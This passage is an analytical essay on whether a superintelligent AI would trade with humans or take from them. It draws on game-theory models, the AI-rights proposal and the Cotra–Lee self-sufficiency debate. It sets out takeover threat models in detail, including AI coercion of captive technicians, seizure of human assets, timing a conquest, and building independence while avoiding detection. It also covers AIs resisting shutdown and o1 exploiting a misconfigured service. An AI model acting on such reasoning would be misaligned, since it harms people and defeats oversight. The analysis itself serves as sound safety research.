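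People might still live on income from what they own. Restrepo argues that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise in his AGI economy even if wages fell, because people own those resources just as they own their labour. A farmer whose work had become worthless could rent a field to the agent for solar panels. This helps only landowners, and only if the agent pays rent instead of taking the land.

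### Whether a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues against the view, held by some people, that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much energy elsewhere. He imagines a Dyson shell, a set of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. Earth receives only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of that light, so leaving a hole in the shell for Earth would reduce the energy the AI collects by less than a billionth.

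Yudkowsky compares asking an AI to leave a hole in its solar collectors, so that sunlight can reach Earth, to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay. Likewise, an AI that doesn't care about people would be slightly worse off for leaving the hole and would get nothing it wanted in exchange.

Yudkowsky compares offering to work for the sunlight to planning to get the $77 by selling Arnault a cookie. Even if a cookie were worth $77 to him, he would buy one for less from someone else. The AI would sell us the light only if we could produce more with it than the AI could, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if we could.

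Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so an equal share for each of 8 billion people would be 22 MW. Even with today's chips, the GPUs that might match a human brain draw at most 560 kW, about a fortieth of that share. Most people would therefore have to do work worth far more than their brainpower to earn that share. A technician who keeps 8 MW of equipment running wouldn't earn 22 MW either.

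One reply is that the AI might not want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky answers that a company whose AI settled for a single solar panel would call it a failure and build another AI. He also cites a hacking test in which OpenAI's o1 model found that its target had failed to start, then used a misconfigured service to restart it and get the answer. This is decent evidence that training on hard problems makes systems persistent, but weak evidence that they would want unlimited energy, since o1 stopped once it had solved the problem.

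A better reply is that the AI might care about people very slightly. The first commenter under the essay asks Yudkowsky to respond to arguments by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, which another researcher, Carl Shulman, largely accepts. Christiano argues that keeping humanity alive would take so few resources that even a tiny amount of concern could be enough. The AI wouldn't need to leave the hole. Yudkowsky says that 8 billion people run on about 800 GW, which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Producing food would take many times more energy, but the total could still be a tiny fraction of the energy lost through the hole.

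Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so with a tiny share of its resources. He objects that the argument then depends almost entirely on whether the AI cares, and hardly on the size of the solar system. I think he's right about that, and right about an agent with a fixed goal that gives people no weight. But the size of the share does matter if real systems end up with some weak concern for people, because such an AI might give up a billionth of its resources to spare us, but not a tenth.

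The sunlight argument also barely applies to an agent that still needs people for upkeep. Such an agent can't build a Dyson shell, and darkening the Earth would kill the people who repair its chips. By the time it could use nearly all the Sun's light, it would almost certainly have machines to do the repairs.

### What a single agent can get

A resource can be plentiful but out of reach for a particular agent. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An agent that wants more compute has to rent it from companies like these, persuade somebody to rent it for the agent, or get it some other way.

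Money may not be enough to buy memory. SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM through 2029. Sellers now want contracts of up to five years, with buyers paying 25 to 30% in advance, and some AI companies reportedly house employees next to Samsung's factories to check on deliveries every day. The head of the memory company TeamGroup warns that some buyers may soon find no memory even at high prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Team Group CEO warns memory crisis could reach point*. An agent with cash but no supply contract should value a repair at more than the server's rental price, because it may be unable to replace the server.

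The agent might also need people for reasons other than repairs. Someone has to sign the supply contract, hold the bank account and visit the factory. A robot that could replace a server board wouldn't help with any of these unless the seller was willing to deal with it.

Other agents might have compute but no money. An agent that can't rent out its GPUs can't raise the technician's $60, even though the repair would give it 5,760 GPU-hours. Even the largest companies can be limited by cash. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment by five of them was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so they would need to borrow or use savings to keep expanding at that rate.

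The effect of offering higher wages also depends on whether the shortage is local or worldwide. A site that lacks a technician can attract one from another city by offering more. When technicians are scarce everywhere, a higher offer mostly takes one from another employer, and wages keep rising until someone gives up a repair or trains more people.

### The four results together

| Scarce resource | Is it scarce in late 2026? | How fast it can grow | What people add | Cost of the job: technician or robot | Does the agent hire? |
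|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Sales grow about 2.5 times a year, memory much more slowly | Chip and memory factories, repairs, salvage | 41 or 72 to 2,547 GPU-hours | Yes |
| Power | In some places | OpenAI's capacity tripled yearly, but some grids are full | Power plants, lines, permission to connect | 7 or 28 to 2,800 kWh | Yes, unless identical chips are idle |
| Physical work | Probably at some sites | Training takes time, and robots start from a tiny base | The work itself, and building robots | Up to $11,520, with no robot available | Yes, at the highest price |
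| Land, sunlight and materials | Land rarely, some materials possibly | Land and sunlight hardly at all, materials slowly | Mining, refining, and land they own | 146 or 28 to 2,800 kWh | Only if the robot needs a lot of compute |

People are generally worth paying when they use little of what is scarce and do much to relieve the shortage. To value a person's work, the agent subtracts the amount of each resource the person uses from the amount the work saves or adds, multiplies the difference by that resource's shadow price, and sums the results. If the total is positive, the agent gains from the work, but it should still use a robot if the robot's total is higher.

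Resources that aren't scarce don't affect whether a trade is worthwhile, because their shadow price is zero. That is why the technician's food didn't matter to the agent that was short of chips, and why the server repair was worthless to the agent that had identical chips to spare but too little power. When land or energy is scarce for everyone, every person uses some of it, but the agent has a reason to trade only with those whose work it needs.

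## Checking whether taking would pay better than trading

Even when an agent would gain by trading for human work, it may gain more by taking it. Comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than leaving each other alone. In the earlier example, giving a person 2 designs for each of two repairs left the agent with 96 designs instead of 90, but it might end up with more by making the person work for nothing.

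Suppose the agent would have to spend 2 designs a day on food and a locked door to force the person to do the repairs. It would then keep 98 designs, so it would rather use force than pay 2 designs per repair. It would still rather buy repairs at any price below 1 design each, so the option of force lowers the most it would pay from 5 designs per repair to 1, even if it never uses force. Likewise, an agent that was sure to win a war against humanity would give up no more to avoid the war than it would lose by fighting.

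In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) uses four games to work out when an AI would hold back, with people in a weaker position in each successive game. (This is Henry Thompson of the University of Mississippi, not the Thompson who responded to Restrepo.) The AI gives human welfare no weight and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips.

### When people can punish theft

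In the mildest game, the AI either buys the zinc or steals it, and people then decide whether to punish a theft. They can take the zinc back and also fine the AI, limit its electricity and compute, or cut off its internet access. The AI does best if it steals and gets away with it, and worst if people punish it, so it buys whenever it expects punishment.

People will punish a theft only if that costs them less than tolerating it. If it costs $40,000 to recover stolen spare parts and punish the agent that took them, the threat of punishment is believable for a theft of $100,000 but not for one of $10,000. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some theft by AI, as they already tolerate some crime. But an agent could steal $10,000 worth of parts a hundred times. People would then have to treat the thefts as one case worth $1 million, or punish the early ones at a loss to discourage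 the rest. The game has only one round, so it includes neither response.

### When people can move away

In the next game, several equally strong AIs each control an area, and no government can punish them. People can move some of their zinc production from one area to another. Each AI can either skim, which means taking little enough that people stay, or take everything, after which people leave for good.

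The AI skims if:

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

- S is what it gets in the year when it takes everything.
- s is what it gets in each later year, after people have left.
- T is what it gets each year by skimming.
- δ is its discount factor from one year to the next.

Skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ) to the AI, and taking everything is worth S now plus δs/(1 − δ) later. Comparing the two gives the condition. Put more simply, the condition compares what the AI loses and gains by waiting a year before taking everything. It gives up S − T now, but next year it gets S instead of s.

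Suppose taking everything gives the AI 100 at once (S) and 5 in each later period (s), while skimming gives it 30 every period (T). Let δ be the value the AI places on a unit received next period relative to one received now. The AI skims if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. If δ is 0.8, skimming is worth 150 in total and taking everything is worth 120. If δ is 0.7, skimming is worth 100 and taking everything is worth about 112.

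This protection depends on how much people can take with them. Technicians can take their skills abroad, but they can't take a power plant or a chip factory. Thompson also assumes that the rival AI takes less, perhaps because it wants less zinc or is kinder. If the AIs agreed not to compete, people would have nowhere better to go.

### When one AI rules alone

If a single AI controls everything, people can't leave, but the AI may still choose not to take all they have. People who have just lost everything will produce less zinc next year, so the AI has a reason to leave them enough to make continued production worthwhile. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a settled ruler may treat subjects better than a passing bandit would. The same condition applies as before, except that T is now a tax, and s is low because people have stopped producing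 much.

An AI that meets this condition taxes people and gives them nothing in return. The AI never trades in this game or the previous one, because Thompson assumes that trade would earn it less than every other option, including robbing people it has already ruined. That assumption may be too pessimistic. If people worked so much better for pay that trade earned the AI 40 a year after wages, it would rather pay them than tax them. It would then need a δ of only about 0.63 to prefer paying them to taking everything.

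The condition gets harder to meet as the AI learns to use what it seizes. A seized power plant would soon stop without its staff, but an AI whose robots could run the plant would keep getting power from it. In the model, that raises s:

| What the AI gets each year after taking everything (s) | Lowest δ at which it prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 15 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 30 or more | None |

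If s is at least T, trading can't pay better than taking, however patient the AI is, because the AI gets at least as much each year after taking everything as it would from the tax.

An AI that expects s to rise can wait before taking everything. If its δ is 0.9, it does best by taxing people until s passes about 22 and then seizing what they have. Many years of steady taxation would therefore be poor evidence that the AI would never take the rest.

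Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. But the AI also has to expect to stay in control. If it cares equally about every year but sees a 10% chance each year that people or a rival will remove it, its δ is effectively 0.9, which is enough when s is 5 but not when s is 25.

Thompson also suggests that the AI might limit its own power, for example by promising a fixed tax rate, so that people would produce more. Since nobody in this game can punish the AI, it isn't clear what would make it keep the promise once s had risen.

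Even a patient AI has a stake only in people who produce something it can tax.

### When people can withhold their work

In the last game, the AI has no lasting stake in people and gets only one chance to take from them. People move first. If they produce a lot of zinc, the AI steals it, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI then has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson adapts this game from a study of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

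The AI pays in advance if:

β ≥ I/E

E is what the AI gets from the trade, I is what it gets by ignoring people and doing something else, and β is the weight it gives to goods that arrive later. If E is 20 and I is 5, the AI pays as long as β is at least 0.25. If robots give it a better alternative that raises I to 15, β must be at least 0.75. Once I reaches 20, the AI no longer pays.

This game fits upkeep better than zinc, because an agent can steal zinc from a warehouse but not a repair that nobody has done yet. Technicians who insist on being paid in advance also have a strong bargaining position if the cooling is about to fail.

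However, the AI in this game can't take back its payment after people deliver the goods. If it could, people would do better to accept food or medical treatment, which they could use immediately, than land or machines. People also need to be able to live without the AI. City technicians don't grow food, so an AI that controlled the food supply could wait until they got hungry. The game also leaves out the option of forcing people to produce.

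Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. That is true in his games, but the failures may not be independent. An AI that became too strong to punish might also be able to stop people from leaving, and the same abilities could help it run what it seized. As s rises, even an AI that is fairly patient by ordinary standards becomes too impatient to refrain from taking.

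### Replacing people with better partners

The survey *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, raises an option missing from all four games. An AI could eliminate people and replace them with better trading partners. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare this to clearing a forest to build homes, which removes species of low economic value to make room for more humans.

Suppose an AI can tax people for 30 a year, or spend 150 now to replace them with machines that bring in 50 a year. At a δ of 0.8, the tax is worth 150 and replacement is worth 250 − 150 = 100, so the AI keeps the people. At 0.9, the tax is worth 300 and replacement is worth 500 − 150 = 350, so the AI replaces them. Patience made the AI less likely to rob people in the earlier games, but here it makes the AI more likely to replace them, because the spending comes first and the returns come later. If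 the AI could also seize people's assets when it replaced them, replacement would be worth even more.

Defenders of trade reply that better technology would also make people easier to deal with, so we can't assume that removing them would come to take fewer resources than trading with them. That's a fair point about negotiating and giving instructions. But the AI would have to spend resources on removing people only once, while every year they remained, they would use land and energy that it could use itself.

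The argument points to little extra danger while an AI still depends on human skills. A better partner than humans would have to do the repairs that people now do, and an AI that could build one would already be close to doing its own upkeep. But the AI could start replacing people earlier, beginning with the easiest jobs, and use what it gained from human work to get machines that do the harder ones.

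### What colonial history supports

Both sides cite the European colonisation of the Americas. People who doubt that an AI would trade point out that Europeans could buy large areas of land for small quantities of manufactured goods, but often took land by conquest anyway. Others reply that colonists and Native Americans traded a great deal. Furs and deerskins were traded over wide areas, colonists bought large tracts of land, and shell beads called wampum were at times legal currency in Massachusetts. The sceptics answer that this trade was small compared with what the colonists took.

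Neither side gives totals, and it would be hard to produce any. A sale of land under threat of war, for example, could count as either trade or theft.

Whether colonists gained more by trading or by taking depended partly on what they wanted. Trapping animals and preparing their skins took local knowledge and a lot of work, so colonists who drove the trappers away would have lost many of the furs. But settlers could farm land without its previous owners. In the model's terms, s was low for furs and high for land. A Native nation could therefore trade furs for generations and still lose its land once enough settlers had arrived to farm it.

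When colonists wanted labour, they often enslaved people to get it. Unlike the colonists, an AI would share a language with the people it dealt with, which should make trade easier. But colonists also fought each other and sometimes needed Native allies, while a single powerful AI might not need any, so it might have less reason to trade. The comparison shows that trade and conquest can exist side by side, but not which an AI would choose.

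### Work done under threat

Thompson treats slavery as another version of rule by a single AI. A patient AI would give the people it enslaved food, healthcare and education if that increased what it could take from them over time, and it would have no reason for cruelty that reduced their output. They would still be enslaved, however, and Thompson's argument assumes that all human work is equally easy to compel.

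An agent could fairly easily force people to do some upkeep. It can tell a captive technician exactly which power supply to replace, or which optical fibre or coolant filter to clean, and quickly check the result with sensors.

It's much harder to compel someone to find a fault that appears once a week, because a technician who looks carefully and finds nothing is hard to tell apart from one who hasn't tried. With preventive work, the agent may not discover a badly tightened joint until it leaks a year later. A frightened worker also has little reason to point out recurring problems, and a chip engineer whose knowledge isn't written down could pretend not to know the answer.

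Even simple jobs give a captive the chance to do damage. In the earlier repair example, a technician's pay was worth 300 designs a visit. Suppose holding a technician captive takes the equivalent of 60 designs a visit for food and housing and 100 for locks and surveillance, so force saves the agent 140. In the same example, one loose cable lost the agent 7,200 designs. If force led to two more such faults in every 100 visits, whether from sabotage or exhaustion, the agent would lose an average of 144 designs a visit, more than it saved.

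The agent could reduce this risk, and so compel more kinds of work, by instructing and watching the technician at every step. But if it knows every step and can check each one, it needs the technician only for the manual work. The work that is easiest to compel is therefore also work the agent could give to a robot once it had one that was dexterous enough.

The number of people an agent would have to coerce also matters. It might be able to hold a few hundred technicians at one site, but not everyone in its supply chain, and the others could stop work or leave when they heard what had happened to the technicians.

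### An AI that can't trust its own guards

An agent that used force on many people would probably need others to act for it, and they might turn against it. Gans (2017) argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that this risk could stop an AI from seeking power at all.

In Gans's model, a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one, and an AI that only wants paperclips starts with no power. He assumes that this AI can improve itself only by creating specialist AIs, and that to gain power it must create one that specializes in gaining power. But a specialist that became stronger than the paperclip AI would take its resources too and use them to gain more power. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches that specialist on. It does create research AIs, because they have no power to take anything from it, and it gets its resources by trading.

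The obvious solution is to give the specialist the goal of serving the paperclip AI. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain its work was finished. Since switching itself off would be irreversible, it might keep gathering power in case the paperclip AI needed more. That is possible, but the specialist wouldn't necessarily keep everything it gathered. Suppose trade would bring the paperclip AI 10 units for certain and force could bring it 100. If it wants as many units as possible, it should use force once it sees more than a 10% chance that the specialist will hand over the 100.

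Gans accepts that his argument fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, because the AI would then need no specialist. He leaves open whether this is possible. An AI might also be able to use copies of itself that share its goal. Thompson considers what he calls a harder case, in which the AI is strong enough to control any AIs that work for it.

The argument is also weaker for the kind of force needed to make people do repairs. Locks and cameras don't have goals, so an agent could hold a few technicians captive without creating a powerful rival. Human guards could turn on it, but a few guards couldn't take over everything it owned.

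Gans concludes that an AI that gets everything through voluntary trade can't make people worse off. This goes too far, because an AI that never stole anything could still outbid people for land and electricity.

### Contracts that courts can enforce

While people can still punish an AI, the law could make trade more attractive to it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law makes trade less attractive. An AI is its owner's property, and owners have good reason to shut down or retrain an AI whose goals differ from their own. The AI then has reason to resist, since it couldn't achieve its goals after being shut down or retrained. If it tries to escape, the owner and the government have even more reason to stop it.

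They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. For example, suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each instead of 3.

A treaty wouldn't solve this, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, since people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. Threatening to punish the AI would add little deterrence if it already expected to be shut down.

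The proposal would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can. An AI could then trade a cure for a cancer for computing power, or hire technicians, under a contract that either side could enforce in court. Under present law, the AI's owner could empty its account before it paid the technicians.

Each such deal makes both sides a little richer, and they can keep making more. If trade adds 0.5 a year to each side's payoff in the example, three years of peace are worth 4.5, more than the 4 from a surprise attack. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, which yields 1, than by holding back, which yields 0. Trade therefore makes peace a stable outcome, but mutual attack is stable too, so each side also has to trust that the other sees the benefit of peace.

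In *44*, a podcast interview with Salib, Filan (2025) asks whether reputation could sustain trade without new rights, since most purchases are too small to be worth a lawsuit and a company that cheats its customers soon becomes known for it. Salib answers that trade without law tends to stay within small, close groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. That might describe an agent and its regular technicians, but it doesn't describe the global supply chain for chips.

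The benefits of trade may also be smaller than Salib and Goldstein hope. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) presents a model in which weaker agents don't use the products of much more powerful ones, and so gain nothing from them. A cancer cure seems an obvious exception, unless the AI charged as much as the cure was worth to the buyer. Sotala and Yampolskiy also worry that an AI could respect people's property and still ruin them, by selling them addictive substances or persuading them to accept one bad deal after another. Courts would help the AI do this if they enforced those contracts.

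Salib agrees that the argument doesn't apply to an AI so strong that it has little to lose from a war. But he adds that strength alone doesn't determine whether an AI would take or trade. No army could stop the United States from seizing Guatemala's natural resources, he says, but it buys coffee from Guatemala because trade is cheaper than war. The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because the United States would also have to consider how other countries would react, while a single dominant AI wouldn't.

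The most serious objection is that trade may have a foreseeable end. Suppose both sides know that in ten years the AI will have no more use for human work. They would then expect a war in the tenth year, so each has a reason to attack in the ninth, and by the same reasoning in the eighth, and so on back to today. The AI that ruled alone could safely wait for s to rise because nobody threatened it, but waiting is dangerous when each side can still destroy the other.

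Salib accepts this and tells Filan to be "medium worried" about it. Trade can keep the peace only if it isn't obvious to both sides that trade will end soon. Filan asks whether that means people shouldn't investigate the question, or should at least keep the answer from the AI. Salib would generally prefer to know more about the future, and suggests using the peaceful years to change it. For example, an AI might keep its rights only if it complied with rules that slowed the development of more capable systems. Whether it agreed would depend on how it rated its chances in a war now and how soon it expected to manage without people.

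## Estimating when self-provision becomes the better choice

An agent might want to manage without people long before its own machines became cheaper than technicians. Similarly, companies sometimes make a part that would be cheaper to buy, because losing the supplier would do them too much harm.

### Paying extra for independence

Suppose an agent can buy all its upkeep for 1 unit a year. It could instead build machines for 10 units and run them for 3 units a year. If it borrows the 10 units at 5%, it pays 0.5 units a year in interest, so self-provision costs 3.5 units a year.

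Now suppose that losing its suppliers would cost the agent 1,000 units, because its chips would stop running. If p is the chance of this happening in any one year, buying costs an average of 1 + 1,000p a year. The agent should build the machines if:

1 + 1,000p > 3.5

Self-provision is the better choice for the agent when p, the yearly chance of a cut-off, is above 0.25%, or one cut-off every 400 years on average. This holds even though trade is cheaper in every year without a cut-off.

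The answer depends heavily on how much the agent would lose in a cut-off. If it would lose only 100, p would have to be above 2.5% before the agent should build its own machines. The agent can also reduce the loss by storing spare parts. If this costs 0.5 a year and cuts the loss from 1,000 to 400, the agent should buy its upkeep without a stockpile when p is below about 0.08%, add the stockpile when p is between 0.08% and 0.5%, and build its own machines when p is above 0.5%.

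Self-provision also gets cheaper as machines improve. If the cost of building and running them falls by 20% a year, self-provision costs about 1.8 a year after three years and is the better choice whenever p is above 0.08%. After six years, it costs less than 1 a year, so the agent should switch even if its suppliers are perfectly reliable.

But an agent that expects prices to fall has a reason to wait. By building next year instead of now, it saves 2 units on the machines, 0.5 in interest and 2 on a year's upkeep. It should therefore build now only if the chance of a cut-off this year is above 0.45%.

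### Delay, detection and conflict

These calculations assume that the machines are ready at once and that nobody objects to them. If they take five years to build, the 10 units grow to about 12.8 with interest before the machines do any work. That raises the threshold only from 0.25% to 0.26%, but the agent still depends on its suppliers for those five years.

Detection matters more, because people who notice an AI building its own power plants and repair robots might cut it off in response. If the project adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a cut-off in each year of construction, its expected cost rises by almost 50 units. At 5% interest, that is about 2.5 units a year, which roughly doubles the threshold to 0.5%. If the project adds 5 percentage points a year, the threshold is about 1.4%. It is higher still if people would also destroy the machines or shut down the AI.

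Cotra suggests people could watch for such projects, because an AI that tried to take over would have to take steps towards self-sufficiency. She notes that an AI could manipulate or coerce people into building what it needs, perhaps in secret.

However, an agent may not have to start the project itself. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. The agent would then avoid both the expense of setting up and the penalty for getting caught, though its owners would still control the machines, at least at first.

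### Why the last few per cent matter

The cost of the machines depends partly on closure, the engineering term for the share of its own parts and inputs that a production system can make.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (NASA, 1982) describes a Moon factory, designed by one team in a summer 1980 study, that would start as a 100-ton "seed" and build more of itself from lunar soil. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the calculation that led NASA to fund the study. By that calculation, an ordinary 100-ton factory on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells, while one that could copy itself would take less than 20 years.

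The NASA team separated closure into matter, energy and information, meaning that a closed system has to make its own parts, power itself and control itself. The team thought computers or human operators on Earth might have to supply some of the control. An advanced AI could do that job itself, so it would be more likely to fall short on parts than on control.

A factory with full closure makes all its own components and, as *Are self replicating machines feasible* points out, all the tools that make them. Each new tool has parts of its own, which may need further tools. Suppose a design starts with 100 parts, and making each part requires an average of 0.8 new ones. The full list is then 100 + 80 + 64 and so on, for a total of 500 parts. If each part requires an average of 0.95 new ones, the total is 2,000, and if the average is 1 or more, the list never ends.

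The NASA team was confident that the list ends, because the world's machines, run by people, can already make all the world's machines. But the team didn't know how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space put achievable closure at 90 to 96%. Engineers call the parts a factory can't make for itself "vitamin parts", since the human body also has to get some vitamins from outside. NASA gives microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. At 96% closure, rockets would have to carry only 4% of the factory's mass to the Moon.

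A factory would have to process much more soil to get the last few per cent of the chemical elements it needed. On the team's figures, it could get over 90% of them by processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of output. Getting all of them would take 45 kilograms if it used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms if it used the 84 elements found in American industry. The team therefore suggested that importing the last 5 to 10% might be more economical.

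These figures count elements by weight, so they understate how hard chips are to make. Freitas and Merkle say chips top everyone's list of vitamin parts because it takes many tons of equipment to make a few ounces of them. A lunar factory that couldn't get new chips could keep working for a while without adding robots, but an AI would slowly lose its capacity to think as its chips failed, even if its machines could make 96% of their own weight.

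Partial closure is still worth having. Suppose the agent needs 100 kinds of part, each from a different supplier with a 0.1% chance of stopping in any year. The chance of losing at least one supplier is 9.5% a year. If the agent makes 96 of the parts itself, the chance falls to 0.4%, but losing any of the four remaining suppliers would do as much damage as before. The agent could store years' worth of the other four parts if they were light, but it would need a supplier again when they ran out.

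Assembling a machine is only part of making it, as a real factory shows. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the Japanese company FANUC's plans for a plant where robots would make other robots with only 100 supervisory staff. According to IMD's *Beyond chatbots*, FANUC has run a factory since 2001 in which robots assemble robots without human supervision. The NASA team planned to start with machines that assembled copies of themselves from ready-made units, then move on to smaller components, and only then build the machines that make the parts, a stage that assembly alone doesn't cover.

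### Cotra's definition and the two forecasts

Cotra's standard for self-sufficient AI, that it could keep copying itself if every human died, is even more demanding than full closure. The AI must know how to run a power plant, and the robots to replace the people who run the plants must already exist.

Cotra's definition also requires the system to grow. She expects it would have to find new materials and sources of power, cope with its own pollution and protect itself from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. An agent that only wanted to keep its present chips running and replace them as they wore out could manage without people before it met her definition.

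In early 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and gave it a better than even chance of existing within ten. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his forecast partly on how slowly other robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he wrote about Starship's wheeled robots, which delivered lunch along pavements. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that repairs, the human labour needed to look after them and thin profit margins held them back. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype humanoid with all the abilities it needs to 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

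### Hands and repair bills

Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough hands. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it takes precise force, and human hands have many touch sensors to help control it. Cotra thinks the main problem is more likely to be the robots' software. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful without changing their bodies.

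Robots' hands seem less important to the disagreement than repairs. Clara Collier, who moderates the debate, mentions the argument that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to do what cameras can't. Lee himself later says that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could still do most tasks, even if people had to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

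Lee points out that a human body can work for decades, while a robot with an elbow motor that wears out every week isn't worth buying. The $100,000 robot described earlier cost $2.74 an hour. A $2,000 repair every week would raise that to about $17. At a fifth of human speed, the robot would then cost $85 instead of $14 to do what a human does in an hour, which is more than the technician's $60.

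Cotra asks whether Lee would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed the robots were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee accepts that costs would fall predictably as production grew, but thinks reliability is much harder to predict. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly, and it was very hard to tell when it would reach 99.99%.

Lee's point that people would still do the last 1% of many jobs matters more as production grows. If machines did 99% of the work and output grew a hundredfold, the same number of people would have jobs as before. An agent in that economy would have far more machines but would still need people to keep them running.

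### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind their machines and textbooks. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because so much of the workers' knowledge is tacit, meaning they have never written it down. For example, one engineer might know which settings stop a particular machine from causing a fault.

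A personal blog post by dnhkng, *The Silicon Leash*, makes a similar case with figures from the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung. It claims that at one advanced level of manufacturing, over 90% of TSMC's chips worked in 2025, compared with about 50% of Samsung's, although both had the same equipment and similar research budgets. It also says that American engineers needed 12 to 18 months of training in Taiwan before working at TSMC's plant in Arizona. The post concludes that an AI would depend on human cooperation for at least 10 to 20 years, and that it would lose this manufacturing knowledge if it took control by force.

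If the figures are right, money and machines can't quickly replace experience. But an AI without that experience might still have chips. At those rates, Samsung has to make 1.8 times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones, which an agent that only wanted to survive could tolerate.

Cotra offers two other replies. Companies could train AI on the factory's tacit knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Or AI might become good enough at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

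The first reply depends on how much companies would gain by automating chip factories. Lee isn't sure that labor limits production. He suspects that machines already do most of the routine work and that the remaining workers are there to fix them. Cotra thinks the gain would come from building more factories, because TSMC can't expand fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that passing on the expertise is the hard part.

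Neither Collier nor Cotra has data on how much of a chip factory's work machines already do. Collier notes that the supply chain also includes many obscure parts, and that companies would have less reason to train an AI to make each of them. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would take over those jobs together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

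### A route through biology

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without large numbers of ordinary robots, because a superintelligent system in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably manage this, but that it might take decades. He says people have built planes that outperform birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Human cells can also repair themselves, unlike ordinary manufactured parts.

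Small machines would make closure easier. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine may weigh about 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, while a proposed robot arm of about 4 million atoms would weigh only about 50 times as much as each of its parts. The arm would have much less to build before it had copied itself, but it is only a design, while the chip-making machine is real.

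### What would change their minds, and the evidence so far

Cotra would want one graph of how quickly robot hands are improving and another of how many humanoid robots factories make. If the software that lets robots handle unfamiliar situations stopped improving, she would expect self-sufficiency through robots to take longer. She would also expect to see machines, humanoid or not, take over more of the work in chip factories and power production.

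Lee would watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest to him that he was wrong, even if they weren't amazing. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made very few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role.

Shipments of humanoid robots are rising, but counts differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Another research firm counted more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*, Smart Analytics Global forecasts about 60,000 for all of 2026 and 500,000 in 2030.

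Going from 60,000 robots a year to 100 million would take about 11 doublings. At the past year's growth rate, this would take less than six years, which would fit Cotra's forecast. At the rate Smart Analytics Global expects up to 2030, it would take about 14 years.

The evidence on how useful humanoid robots are is closer to what Lee expects. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that 7,000 humanoids were sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Many weren't doing productive work, and carmakers were testing a handful or at most a few dozen in each plant. By comparison, companies installed about 542,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2024. An ninh Thủ đô reports that industrial and commercial buyers bought more than 70% of humanoids in the first half of 2026, up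 from about 50% a year earlier, but that few of the robots were yet doing economically valuable work.

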